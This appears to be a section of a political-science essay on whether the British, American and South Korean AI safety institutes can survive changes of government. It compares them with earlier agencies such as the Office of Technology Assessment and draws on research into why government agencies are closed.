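*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) found that a British public body's yearly risk of closure did not depend on the political distance between the current government and the one that set it up. The study covered 723 arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, and 420 of them closed between 1985 and 2008. The finding is surprising because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually undo what its predecessor did, which should make a change of party more dangerous for public bodies in Britain than in Washington.

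A body's purpose and legal form mattered much more. Regulators had about half the yearly risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups, and bodies with executive powers had about half the risk of purely advisory ones. Technical expertise seemed to lower the risk by about a quarter, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. An institute that offers expert advice but has no regulatory powers is therefore not in the safest group.

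The finding about parties is somewhat tentative because power changed hands only once in those years, in 1997. Greasley and Hanretty suggest several explanations for the finding. British governments may not design agencies to serve their own side, or they may spare each other's agencies to avoid retaliation. Agencies might also adapt just enough for new ministers to leave them alone, which resembles what the British and American institutes did in 2025.

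*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, found that politics affected the survival of executive agencies, which carry out departments' work under ministers. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others, and their replacements performed no better. Agencies that relied less on money from the government's budget had some protection from closure.

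AISI is more like these agencies than an arm's-length body, because it has always been part of a department and ministers set its priorities. A new minister from the same party could therefore be as dangerous to it as a change of governing party. Publicity is also a risk, but the institute's influence depends on people noticing its warnings.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members on science and technology. The office was unusually well protected from presidents. It belonged to the legislative branch, so the White House didn't review its budget, and six Democrats and six Republicans from Congress sat on its board. It published about 750 reports.

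Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and they started with Congress's own budget. They ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995. Critics had complained that its studies took too long and overlapped with the work of other congressional bodies. Defenders argued that the studies had saved the government far more than they cost, but this economic argument didn't keep the office open.

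Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law. Members have tried to revive it several times without success. The Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work.

None of the office's protections guarded it against Congress, its only customer and only source of money. After control of Congress changed, leaving the office out of the annual spending bill was much easier than passing a separate bill to repeal the law that established it. Some agencies avoid this danger by funding themselves through fees or sales, but the office had neither, and neither do the AI institutes.

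Expert bodies can also make enemies by doing their job. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research body in the Department of Agriculture, made cotton price forecasts that some members of Congress disliked, and its survey of a Mississippi community angered southern conservatives. After Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished it and gave its functions to two other services. An AI institute that reports a serious flaw in a popular model runs a similar risk.

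### Four kinds of survival

Researchers disagree about when an agency has ended. Lewis counts an agency as closed if it has a new name, a new location and new functions, but not if it has only been renamed or moved to another department. The British institute has undergone all three changes since February 2025, though not all at once. Greasley and Hanretty are stricter. They argue that a reputation belongs to a named body, so renaming it erases much of what people believe about it. On that view, both the British and the American institutes ended in 2025.

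A change of government can affect an institute's name, staff, tasks and independence differently, so it helps to look at each separately. Independence here means the freedom to reach and publish findings the government dislikes. For example, Congress abolished the National Biological Service in 1995, but most of its people and functions moved to the United States Geological Survey.

| Body | Name | Staff | Tasks | Independence |
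|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, after 1995 | Survives in law | Gone | Some done elsewhere | Gone |
| National Biological Service, after 1995 | Gone | Mostly moved | Mostly moved | Lost its separate status |
| British institute, late 2026 | Changed once | Chair stayed after the 2024 election | Mostly kept, without bias | Still publishes unwelcome findings, but ministers could stop it |
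| American centre, late 2026 | Changed twice | Departures and no permanent director | Security tests kept and expanded, fairness and content labelling dropped | Weak |

### Why Britain's institute came through easily

The July 2024 election was a fairly mild test of the British institute, because Lewis's explanation of why agencies close depends on their opponents taking power, and Labour didn't oppose the institute. Labour wanted stronger rules for the most powerful models than the Conservatives had offered. In November 2024 Kyle said a planned AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it more independence from ministers.

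Some people who had worked on AI under Sunak also stayed involved. Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth in 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the institute, and Hogarth was still chair when Labour renamed it in February 2025. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the letter to Burnham in November 2026, had advised Sunak on AI. This kind of continuity is hard to write into law, but it probably did as much as any framing to keep the tests going.

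The bill to create the arm's-length body never appeared. The government instead moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, where Burnham gave it a prominence that few small public bodies have. Because that prominence depends on one prime minister, the institute could lose it under the next. If James and colleagues are right about ministers and well-publicised agencies, the institute's new visibility could also make ministers more likely to target it.

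### How the American centre lost its directors

The American institute faced a harder test because Trump took office determined to undo Biden's AI policy. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The institute stayed in NIST and kept most of its security work, but its leadership became much less stable in 2026, long after the change of president.

Collin Burns became director in April and left in less than a week. According to 张's article *特朗普新任命的"AI沙皇"辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the *Washington Post* reported that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so excluding people on these grounds shrinks the pool of possible directors whenever the government is in a dispute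 with a developer.

His successor, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and Raman still held both jobs in November. An acting head who also runs a large agency has limited time for a small centre and little reason to enter a dispute over it.

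The government also made some of its biggest decisions about AI models without giving the centre a leading role. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. It lifted the directive at the end of the month, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plan. 张 reports that the centre, which is part of the department, didn't play a central role, though its staff may have advised Lutnick privately.

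In July the White House set up a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. It named Commerce and Homeland Security among the participating agencies but not the centre, though the centre could take part through Commerce. After the Anthropic directive ended, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an independent, industry-run standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body would do much of what the institute was founded to do.

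### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal work on AI, and Trump gave it the aims of keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other members: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune named nobody from NIST, although its list may not have been complete.

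By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that centre staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that Trump had also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. The president therefore has several sources of advice on AI risk, and the centre is probably one of the least powerful.

New bodies don't necessarily push out old ones. Lewis found that agencies faced less danger in years when the government was creating many others, although Kaufman had thought that competition for money would eliminate some of them. The more immediate problem is the informal reporting line. A formal transfer would at least appear in an order that Congress and the public could read, but an informal arrangement lets a White House official influence what the centre tests or publishes while the Commerce Department remains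 responsible on paper. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make such policy. The centre's staff may well be such experts, but no law protects their judgement.

### South Korea's law and its change of president

South Korea is a rare case of a country passing an AI law and changing president within months. The government opened its AI safety institute on 27 November 2024. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gives the institute a legal basis. Lee Jae-myung won the election to replace Yoon in June 2025, and the Act came into force in January 2026.

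The institute survived these changes, and in July 2026 South Korea was still a member of the international network. But the law hasn't yet had to protect the institute from a hostile president. Lee's party had a majority in the Assembly when the Act passed and had supported it, and Lee had campaigned on making South Korea one of the world's leading AI powers, an aim the Act supports. The law might not protect the institute very well against a hostile president, since under it the minister only "may" run the institute.

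The Assembly passed a law on AI in the middle of a constitutional crisis because both sides already wanted it. Supporters of an institute probably have their best chance of getting a statute while nobody powerful opposes it. Britain was in that position in 2024 but did not pass a statute.

### Putting the American centre into law

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill that would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That name would have some protection from presidential changes in terminology, because Trump's September order on "Super Intelligence" doesn't apply to statutes. The new name had not taken effect by November.

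The bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit, conceded that nobody yet knew the right number, and withdrew it, Roll Call reported. He expected more work on the bill before it reached the House floor. A legal limit could hurt a testing body, since Congress would have to pass another law to raise it if models became harder to evaluate.

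Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give the centre a statute, set rules on frontier model safety and require monitoring of AI's effects on workers. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Supporters of the centre would have to decide whether the security of a statute is worth suspending those state laws. Including the centre in a larger deal could help its statute pass, as the nuclear insurance bill did for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1957, but the statute could also fail if the deal does.

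Another bill the committee approved that day would direct NIST to support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content. NIST had removed similar work from its agreement with the institute's research partners in March 2025. A task dropped from an institute can thus return through legislation. Lewis noticed more generally that the American government seldom gives up a function once it has taken it on, even when it closes the agency responsible.

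Going by Lewis's estimates, a bill meant to help the centre last should do more than create it. A fixed term for the director might have kept Burns in the job, and Congress could require the centre to submit its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, as some agencies already do. Roll Call mentions neither in its account of the bill. Requiring the centre to publish its evaluations would protect its independence more directly than either, as long as the law let staff withhold dangerous details. All three measures would reduce the president's control, so they would be harder to pass than a change of name.

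### Does a growth or security frame keep an institute alive?

Framing the centre's work around security and innovation may have helped it survive a change of government. In June 2026, members of both parties voted to support a centre with both words in its name, less than eighteen months after a new president had cancelled the order that led to its creation. The centre also kept its cyber and biological tests.

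Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell's 1994 research suggests why such a frame might work. They argued that legal structures offer little protection in two-party parliamentary systems, where the next government can change them. Politicians there protect a policy by spreading its benefits widely and organising the people who gain from it, so that ending it becomes painful. Presenting an institute as useful to investors, defence officials and AI companies could create that kind of support. OpenAI's request for more money for the American centre is one sign of such support.

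The opposing view is that an institute survives this way by giving up what made it useful. The American centre fits that description better than the British one. It lost its work on fairness and then two directors, and then it stopped publishing its model reports, so the centre that supporters rescued in 2025 was less independent a year later. The British institute also lost its work on bias but kept publishing unwelcome findings. Both governments had used the language of security and growth, so that language can't explain the whole difference, and the treatment of directors probably explains more.

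Refusing to adapt can also end an institute. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics kept producing unwelcome findings until a hostile administration arrived, and the Office of Technology Assessment kept a broad remit until it lost its funding. A smaller remit that lasts may be better than a wide one that ends, provided the staff can still report what they find. If an institute drops a subject, people can at least see that it has, and another agency can take the subject up. If it keeps the subject but softens its conclusions, people may keep trusting work that is no longer reliable.

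The dates also weaken the claim that a new frame helps an institute survive a change of party. Both institutes still had "safety" in their names when power changed hands, so each incoming government reframed an institute it had already decided to keep. Neither institute has faced a change of party since. The first tests should come in 2029, when a new American president takes office in January and Britain must hold a general election by August.
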